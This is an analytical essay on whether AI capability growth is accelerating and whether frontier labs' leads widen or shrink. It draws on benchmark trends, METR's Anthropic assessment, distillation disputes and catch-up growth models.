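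A growth rate can rise once, for example because labs find a better way to train models, and then stay at its new level. Growth is exponential both before and after such a rise. It is superexponential only if the rate keeps rising.

How far a lead widens depends on whether growth speeds up once or keeps speeding up. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader, and each developer's progress goes from threefold to ninefold a year when it reaches a certain level. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's rises from about 1.7 to 3 and stays there. If the growth rate instead keeps rising with the level, the ratio keeps rising too.

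The two patterns are hard to tell apart in the first few years. The table shows invented scores on a capability index, where a constant proportional improvement adds the same number of points each year. The pace doubles only once in one case, after the second year, and every two years in the other.

| Year | One step: points gained | One step: total | Continuing rise: points gained | Continuing rise: total |
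|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 28 | 72 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 112 |

After three years the totals are only four points apart. The error interval for a single model can be wider than that. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

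The clearest sign of a continuing rise would be a second increase in the slope without a matching increase in hiring or chips. Knowing the cause of the first increase would also help, because a lab can adopt a new training method only once, whereas a feedback loop should steepen progress again each time better models take over more of the research.

### The step in 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. *METR Time Horizons* gets a larger figure by comparing recent models with METR's original estimate. The doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, so growth became twice as fast. The measured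 acceleration evidently depends a good deal on the baseline.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the change as well as its size. The researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each of four capability records. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This is better than fitting the whole record at once, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

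Three of the four records had accelerated. Two straight lines predicted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This looks like a one-time increase in the rate of progress, but several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on one form of growth.

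The fourth record, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not been training them for. The three records that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The sharpest break in any public record is in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of one), as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

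overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, a typical correct token went from 37 percent to 40 and then 47.

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. METR's estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*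 (2026).

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commentator who posts as gw thinks the break has a mundane cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw says, until around March 2026, when it finished a model known as Spud. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company then had chips to spare for a few larger training runs. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly right.

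The numbers fit this account fairly well. A decline of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 adds up to about 0.08, and loss had already fallen that far between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds GPT-5.2 hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. So the "slow trend" before 2026 is a drop followed by a plateau. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, averaged over March 2023 to autumn 2026, is about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the slope of METR's earlier line.

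Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, is a useful comparison because Anthropic had no such plateau. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's flat years may explain part of the difference. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

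Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

The next few models should help decide between the explanations. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five months at the pace since February, or in about three years at the old pace. If OpenAI has mostly been working through a backlog, the decline in loss should slow once the backlog is gone.

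### Loss and capability disagree

Loss measures only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

This would explain why capability sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss was flat. The reverse happened in 2026. In a 5 December note summarised by Techkoll, METR researchers found no break in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this skill and raw prediction. For now, the sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor evidence that anything a lead depends on has accelerated as much.

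### Straight lines that are curves in other units

Even with perfect data, the same progress can look straight in one unit and curved in another. The commentator dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a steady rise on a capability index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Plotted in hours, that growth bends sharply upward even though it is not superexponential.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's index requires algorithms to be about 15 percent better. On that estimate, a claim that the pace has doubled from eight to 16 points a year implies that the yearly improvement in algorithms has been squared, from threefold to ninefold.

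The conversion assumes that every point represents the same percentage improvement. Suppose early points are worth 15 percent each and later points only 10 percent. Then a rise of eight points a year early on and a rise of 12 points a year later both represent about a threefold annual improvement. The index's yearly gain would have increased by 50 percent, even though the technology was growing exponentially throughout.

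With loss, the error is likely to be in the other direction. Loss can't fall below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and as a model approaches that floor, each further reduction of the same size takes more effective compute. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and halving the distance to it takes about a thousand times the effective compute (an invented but not outlandish figure). Going from 0.95 to 0.90 then takes 3.2 times the effective compute, and going from 0.75 to 0.70 takes 9.3 times. If loss fell in a straight line over time, effective compute would therefore be growing superexponentially. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, so this conversion is quite uncertain.

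*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, combines test scores without assuming any particular pattern of growth over time, so the index's straight-line trends aren't there by design. dprkay suspects a subtler bias, because people write new tests in response to new models, and labs train models in response to new tests.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Most of the AECI's tests are private, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index, according to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

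According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

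Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public case rests on the index, some interviews and METR's judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

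The shape of the change is also in dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay refitted the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and found that it fit quite well. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Successively steeper lines would amount to superexponential growth, but the error bars are large, and dprkay allows that the pattern could be noise.

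Mowshowitz also lists earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, from documents accompanying Anthropic's models. The apparent rise to 1.9 is limited evidence that the pace kept increasing. If the pace changed only once, but somewhat later than October 2025, an average taken from October would still rise gradually as new models arrived.

Anthropic's test is whether its research moves twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company thought it had not reached that point, but was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

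METR's central figures imply close to a doubling of the pace. If AI supplied 80 percent of the extra pace in a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7 times. The earlier period already included some help from AI, so the gain over research with no AI would be larger. Still, this kind of test measures how much AI helps now, so a lab could pass it with a one-time speedup. Superexponential growth depends on whether that help keeps increasing fast enough.

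### One speed-up each

After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist challenged METR's explanation by separating the record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. The 2024 acceleration turned out to be mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such break that year. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but in late 2025, and Epoch AI's public index shows that break.

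If AI assistance had doubled the whole field's pace again after the doubling in 2024, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they did originally. nostalgebraist sees no sign of that, and suggests the simpler explanation that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Anthropic got it later.

This would explain the change of leader without any self-reinforcing lead. Suppose two labs start level on an index. Lab A's pace doubles immediately, from 8 to 16 points a year, and Lab B's doubles a year and a half later, from 10 to 20. Lab A is nine points ahead when Lab B speeds up. Lab B then closes the gap by four points a year, draws level after two and a quarter years, and moves ahead. Someone who saw only the first year and a half would think Lab A was pulling away, while someone who saw only the last year would think the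 same of Lab B.

If two developers follow the same growth equation and don't copy each other, the time lag between them stays constant, so the follower never passes the leader. A follower that does overtake must have had a faster underlying pace, more resources, some of the leader's ideas, or earlier use of some new method.

METR's findings partly support nostalgebraist. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, although Anthropic redacted the details. When METR included models from all developers, progress since October 2025 had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests this differs from Anthropic's figure because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The figures would also differ if Anthropic had been late to start using a method that its rivals already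 used.

But 1.4 is still a speedup. If it could validly be multiplied by Epoch AI's 1.9 for 2024, the field would be moving about 2.7 times as fast as before 2024, which is between one doubling and two. This is only a rough check because the indexes differ, but it suggests that a single staggered step may not be the whole explanation. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's new pace should now hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If it speeds up again without a new training method or a burst of hiring, METR's account becomes much more likely.

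### Signs outside the benchmarks

If research is accelerating, discoveries should eventually accelerate too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries up to August and looked for changes in slope around January 2026.

Reports of security flaws had jumped. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics seemed to have sped up somewhat, but this was harder to measure. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from established lists of open questions, which METR considers weak evidence. METR found no clear acceleration among seven records of algorithms getting more efficient. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI had made five contributions to the contest to train the NanoGPT language model faster, but they accounted for a fairly small share of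 the total gain.

These last records are the closest to the loop that matters for a lead, in which AI finds better algorithms for AI. They are flat, which is only moderate evidence against a strong loop because labs have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. People may also have spent more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve chess programs.

Evidence from inside the labs tends to show effort more than results. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with growth speeding up in 2025 and again in 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

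Revenue is ambiguous in the same way as the capability indexes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed that revenue at the leading companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Todd also thought the price of compute might be starting to rise, as it should if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips.

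### The case that the loop is already running

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, draws a much stronger conclusion. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so nostalgebraist's objection applies to the forecast. If most of Anthropic's acceleration came from a training method, it would be a mistake to extrapolate it as if AI had caused it.

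Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report strongly supports the conclusion that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed. He finds only moderate support for the separate conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after automation with compute held fixed.

He divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. METR's report suggests that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, since about two years of normal progress on the index brought a large increase in labour. He raises his estimate of the second stage only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme compute bottleneck, but a shortage of compute could still cap progress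 at several times today's pace. He thinks the answer "could still go either way", and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project.

The third stage is the return on research. Davidson notes that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this return, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. Hiring may have sped up. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mention it as a leading factor. And if Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI had already shown to work, its speed-up is weak evidence of how much the next round of original research would yield.

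## Adding the follower's ability to copy

If Anthropic sped up in late 2025 by adopting a training method that OpenAI had used first, it benefited from its rival's research. The growth equations have mostly left out this diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to followers through publication, sales, hiring, imitation or theft. When the equations include diffusion, the time lag no longer stays constant, and it can shrink even while the ratio between the two developers' levels grows.

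### A follower that only copies

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner than other farmers. They assumed that the techniques in use catch up with the techniques available at a speed proportional to the gap between them. The same equation works for a leader at level x₁ and a follower at level x₂:

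dx₂/dt = c(x₁ − x₂)

The constant *c* is the copying rate. If the leader stopped advancing, a follower with a *c* of 1 would close 63 percent of the gap in a year. Nelson and Phelps let *c* rise with education, because people have to understand a technique before they can adopt it. An AI developer's *c* would also depend on its chips and on how much the leader reveals.

Dividing the equation by x₂ shows that the follower's growth rate is c(R − 1). A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it grows faster. If the leader grows at a constant rate *g*, the ratio stops changing once the follower is growing equally fast, which happens when

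R = 1 + g/c

Since the ratio is also e^(gD), the time lag settles at D = ln(1 + g/c)/g. The table shows the results for *c* = 1.

| Leader's yearly improvement | Growth rate (g) | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.69 | 1.7 | 9.1 months |
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.5 months |
| 16-fold | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 months |
| 270-fold | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4 months |

When *g* rises from 1.4 to 5.6, the ratio rises from 2.4 to 6.6 while the lag falls from 7.5 months to 4. The follower's technology goes from less than half as good as the leader's to less than a sixth as good, but someone looking only at the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

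Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler version, in which the follower adopts everything after a fixed delay. If the delay stayed at 7.5 months, the same acceleration would raise the ratio to 33. They found this version unsatisfactory because followers should adopt faster when they have more to gain.

The equation may overstate how fast a follower can grow when it is very far behind. With a *c* of 1 and a ratio of 100, the follower would grow at a rate of 99 a year, which no organisation could manage. Its growth rate could instead be set to c(1 − 1/R), which can never exceed *c*. The ratio then settles only if the leader grows more slowly than *c*. With a *c* of 2 and a leader growing at 1.4, it settles at 3.3. If the leader grows at 5.6, the ratio grows without limit, and the time lag eventually lengthens by almost eight months every year.

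### A follower that also does research

Most serious rivals do research of their own as well as copying. Suppose both developers follow the equation dx/dt = k x^(1+s), and copying also removes a fraction of the lead each year. While the lead is small, the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by about s g ln R, so the lead changes at

d(ln R)/dt = (s g − c) ln R

Feedback enlarges the lead at the rate *sg*, and copying erodes it at the rate *c*. With *s* at 0.2, each doubling of a developer's level raises its growth rate by 15 percent. If copying halves a lead every year, *c* is 0.69, and a 20 percent lead would shrink to about 10 percent in a year without feedback. With feedback, the lead shrinks until *g* passes about 3.5, when technology is doubling every ten weeks, and widens after that. In general, the lead widens when technology doubles more than 1/*s* times in the time copying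 alone would take to halve the lead.

A follower that only copies never catches up, because its progress falls toward zero as the gap closes, but at any constant growth rate its ratio to the leader approaches a constant. A follower that also does research closes the gap completely below the threshold, while above it even a tiny lead grows.

The time lag shrinks on both sides of the threshold. For a small lead, the lag is ln R divided by *g*. Feedback increases ln R and *g* at the same rate, *s g*, so these effects cancel and only copying changes the lag. In this example, the lag halves every year, even while the ratio is widening.

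Feedback can take a long time to outweigh copying. A leader that starts by improving threefold a year, with *s* at 0.2, crosses the threshold after about three years, when its technology is 300 times better. By then copying has cut an initial 20 percent lead to 7 percent. The lead takes more than another year to return to 20 percent, by which time the technology has improved about three-million-fold and is doubling every 12 days. Many technologies would reach a ceiling before improving that much.

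In practice the leader often has more researchers or chips too. If the leader grows at 1.4 and the follower would grow at 1.0 by itself, with no feedback and with copying that halves the lead each year, the ratio settles at 1.8 and the lag at about five months. But a follower that did no research and had a copying rate of 1.8 would have the same ratio and lag, so a measured lag isn't enough to determine how much the follower depends on copying.

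If the leader stopped, the follower with its own research would draw level in about six months and then pass it, while the pure copier would only creep closer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make roughly this point. They want American companies to slow down to leave more time for safety work, so they ask what the gap would look like after a slowdown. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models.

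### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The table adds results from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

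| Source | Date (2026) | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight models | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
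| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked level with American models about two months old. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's own tests, some of which outsiders can't see. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to how a model would do at unfamiliar work.

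One example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what a website's users see. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so about 20 times.

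Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag may be too low, even on public tests. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much as the average gap, but the models came out eight and a half months apart. A lag of a few months can also accompany a large difference in strength. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI has measured both the lag and the pace of progress in hacking, which allows a rough comparison with the copying model. It found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months now. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months as estimated in November 2025, and every 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. At the midpoints of the lag ranges, the lag shrank by about a third,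 but the ratio between leader and follower rose only slightly, from 2 to about 2.3. With the copying rate that fits the 2025 figures, the pure-copying equation gives a lag of 6.7 months at the faster pace, near the top of AISI's current range.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The 4.7-month figure covers the whole period since late 2024, so the pace may already have been that fast in 2025. If so, the ratio fell from about 3.3 to 2.3, and copying became faster. The comparison also leaves out the jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will replicate them. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag has grown slightly. It is too early to say whether AI followers as a group are catching up or falling behind.

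### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the form of copying that governments argue about most. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only the stronger model's outputs, so distillation works even when the leader keeps its code and parameters secret.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it listed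 which American models each firm it named had targeted and how the firm had disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the firms allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, and that the agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy.

Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese developers use distillation, but people disagree about whether it is legitimate and how much of their progress it explains. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, and that people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also pointed to the efficiency of Chinese labs. Epoch AI's data fit that account. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index after training with roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.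 GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150 after training with about 11 times as many operations, according to a speculative estimate.

Distillation and efficiency are hard to separate, because answers from a stronger model are good training data, which reduces the compute a developer needs. Kimi K3's win at front-end coding is better evidence of original work, since a pure copier should never get ahead. But it isn't conclusive, because a firm that copies different strengths from several leaders could beat each of them at something.

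Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not keep up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. In the pure-copying model, better blocking would lower *c*. If the leader is improving fourfold a year and *c* falls from 1 to 0.5, the lag settles at 11 months instead of 7.5, and most of the change happens within a year. So if distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, effective blocking should lengthen the measured lags fairly soon. If the lags barely move, either the blocking has failed or the followers didn't need distillation as much as the agencies believe.

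### Diminishing returns to compute

A follower might also catch up without copying. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the returns to training compute fall so steeply that developers with small budgets will eventually approach the performance of the richest. It finds that even a company that expands its training exponentially faster than everyone else would end up with little advantage.

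The argument depends on the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. Suppose two developers' losses both start 0.4 above the floor, and every thousandfold increase in compute halves that distance. The leader increases its compute tenfold a year and the follower threefold. The difference between their losses grows to 0.11 after six years, then shrinks to 0.08 after 12 years and 0.04 after 20. By then the leader has about 30 billion times the follower's compute, which is unrealistic, but both losses are so close to the floor that they differ little.

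In this example the gap widens for six years before it narrows, and a lot could happen in that time. Whether it narrows also depends on the measure, since after 20 years the follower is still 11 times as far from the floor as the leader. If further progress towards the floor keeps adding valuable abilities, the leader's advantage might grow throughout. OpenAI's models went from GPT-4 to groundbreaking mathematics with only a modest fall in loss, so small differences in loss can matter a great deal.

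*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) addresses this problem and extends the argument to the compute a model uses while answering. Scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, must eventually converge, however fast they rise at first. The length of task a model can complete has no maximum, so convergence on that measure isn't guaranteed. So far, though, extra compute during a task has brought sharply diminishing returns in task length too.

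Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the text the models have to predict stays the same. A leader that moves on to new kinds of data or training starts on a new curve, where returns are still high, and the follower has to discover the new approach or copy it. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a larger budget alone could sustain a lead, but it is much less relevant to a lead that comes from better algorithms.

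### Countries that fell behind and countries that caught up

The Industrial Revolution shows how far leads can widen when copying is slow. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's output per person was about three times China's in 1820 and about 15 times China's in 1950. British growth averaged only about 1 percent a year, which was fast by earlier standards but very slow compared with AI. The ratio became so large mainly because China's output per person was no higher in 1950 than in 1820. Historians call this widening gap between the West and most of Asia the Great Divergence.

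After the Second World War, several countries caught up quickly. Japan's output per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973. The pure-copying equation fits these figures if *c* is about 0.07 a year. Ireland's lag behind the United States also began to shrink in the second half of the century.

The AISI figures imply a *c* of 1 or more for hacking ability, at least 14 times Japan's rate. Besides technology, incomes depend on factories, roads and schools, which take decades to build. An AI developer can start using a new training method within months if it has the chips. National history is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI followers can copy, but it shows what copying depends on.

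Secrecy wasn't the main obstacle to copying British technology. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire, left for the United States anyway in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island. India had cotton mills with British machinery from the 1850s, yet the ratio of British to Indian output per person roughly doubled between 1820 and 1913. Colonial rule makes India a special case, but access to machines was not enough for it to catch up.

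Nelson and Phelps would attribute the difference to education, which determines how quickly people can adopt a new technique. The version of their equation that caps the follower's growth fits the Great Divergence better than the original, in which a country 15 times poorer than the leader would have grown very fast. For AI, the equivalent of education is a supply of skilled researchers and enough chips to try out what they learn. The leading Chinese labs have the researchers, but a developer short of chips could hit a cap on its growth if the leader accelerated.

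### Whether copying can keep pace

The simplest way for a leader to slow copying is to hold back its best models, because a follower can't distil a model it can't use. If the leader delays every release by *h* years, the lag in the pure-copying model increases by *h*, and the ratio increases by a factor of e^(gh). With a three-month delay and a *c* of 1, a leader that improves fourfold a year raises its ratio from 2.4 to 3.4, while one that improves 270-fold a year raises it from 6.6 to 27. Withholding models therefore protects a lead much more if progress accelerates.

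Labs may also get better at keeping their methods secret. Hundreds of people at a leading lab now know something valuable, and that knowledge spreads when they change jobs, talk to friends or publish. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will need to understand how the newest models work, so fewer will be able to take that knowledge to a rival. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are an early sign of greater secrecy.

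Theft could undo all of this at once, since a model's parameters fit in a file. But a single theft gives a pure copier only a temporary gain. With a *c* of 1 and a leader improving fourfold a year, the thief would lose half its gain within four months. To stay level, the follower would have to keep stealing or use the stolen model to improve its own research.

AI should make copying easier. Engineers already figure out how a rival's product works by testing it and guessing at the method. AI systems could try thousands of guesses, search every paper and job advertisement for hints, and rebuild software from a description of its behaviour. The follower also knows from the leader's success that a solution exists, which saves it from many dead ends.

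In the model where the follower also does research, whether the lead widens or shrinks depends on how much AI speeds up copying compared with research. The threshold at a *g* of 3.5 assumed that *c* stays at 0.69 however fast the leader improves. A leader that improves threefold a year has a *g* of 1.1, so a *c* of 0.69 is about 0.63 times *g*. If *c* keeps that proportion to *g* as the leader speeds up, the lead shrinks at any speed, because 0.63 is larger than an *s* of 0.2. If *c* rises only with the square root of *g*, the lead starts to widen once the leader's technology is doubling about every three weeks.

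AISI's figures suggest that copying has partly kept up. At the midpoints of the ranges, *g* rose from about 1.0 to 1.8, and *c* in the pure-copying model rose from about 1.0 to 1.4. But the ranges are wide enough to fit almost any relationship between the two, and they come from a period when leaders were still selling most of their best models. Copying by experiment also requires training runs, which take time and chips and which extra AI researchers do little to shorten. Copying seems more likely than not to speed up by less than research does if the leaders withhold their models, and to roughly keep up if they don't.

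Christiano expected commercial pressure to spread new technologies. That pressure also makes it expensive to delay releasing a model for long, because the leading labs rely on revenue and investors to pay for chips. While two labs are close, one that holds back its best model for six months also risks losing customers to the other. The pressure would weaken if a lab's AI became more valuable as a research tool than as a product, or if a government paid for the chips and restricted sales to rival countries.

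## Testing how far the answer depends on the estimates

Nobody knows how well copying will keep up with research, how high the returns to research are, or how far software can still improve. These unknowns don't all matter equally. A simple way to compare them is to once again leave out copying and follow a lead through a given amount of progress.

### The ratio after a given amount of progress

Take a leader and a follower that both obey dx/dt = k x^(1+s). In the solution to that equation, x^(−s) changes at the same constant rate for both developers, so the follower's x^(−s) minus the leader's never changes. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 1/R₀, where R₀ is the starting ratio, this difference is R₀^s − 1. It is still the same when the leader has improved *F*-fold:

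x₂^(−s) − F^(−s) = R₀^s − 1

The ratio *R* is now F/x₂, so multiplying both sides by F^s turns the left side into R^s − 1. Rearranging gives

R = [1 + F^s (R₀^s − 1)]^(1/s)

Neither *k* nor the date appears in the formula, so the ratio after a thousandfold improvement is the same whether the improvement takes a year or a century. If *s* is zero, the ratio stays at R₀.

With fully automated research and equal chips, *s* equals b(r − 1). The table starts from a twofold lead. The middle columns set *b* to 1, and the last column fixes *a* at 0.3 instead of fixing *b*.

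| Returns to research (r) | Ratio after 10-fold progress, b = 1 | After 1,000-fold, b = 1 | After 1,000-fold, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2.9 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 199 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 1,001 | 6.0 |

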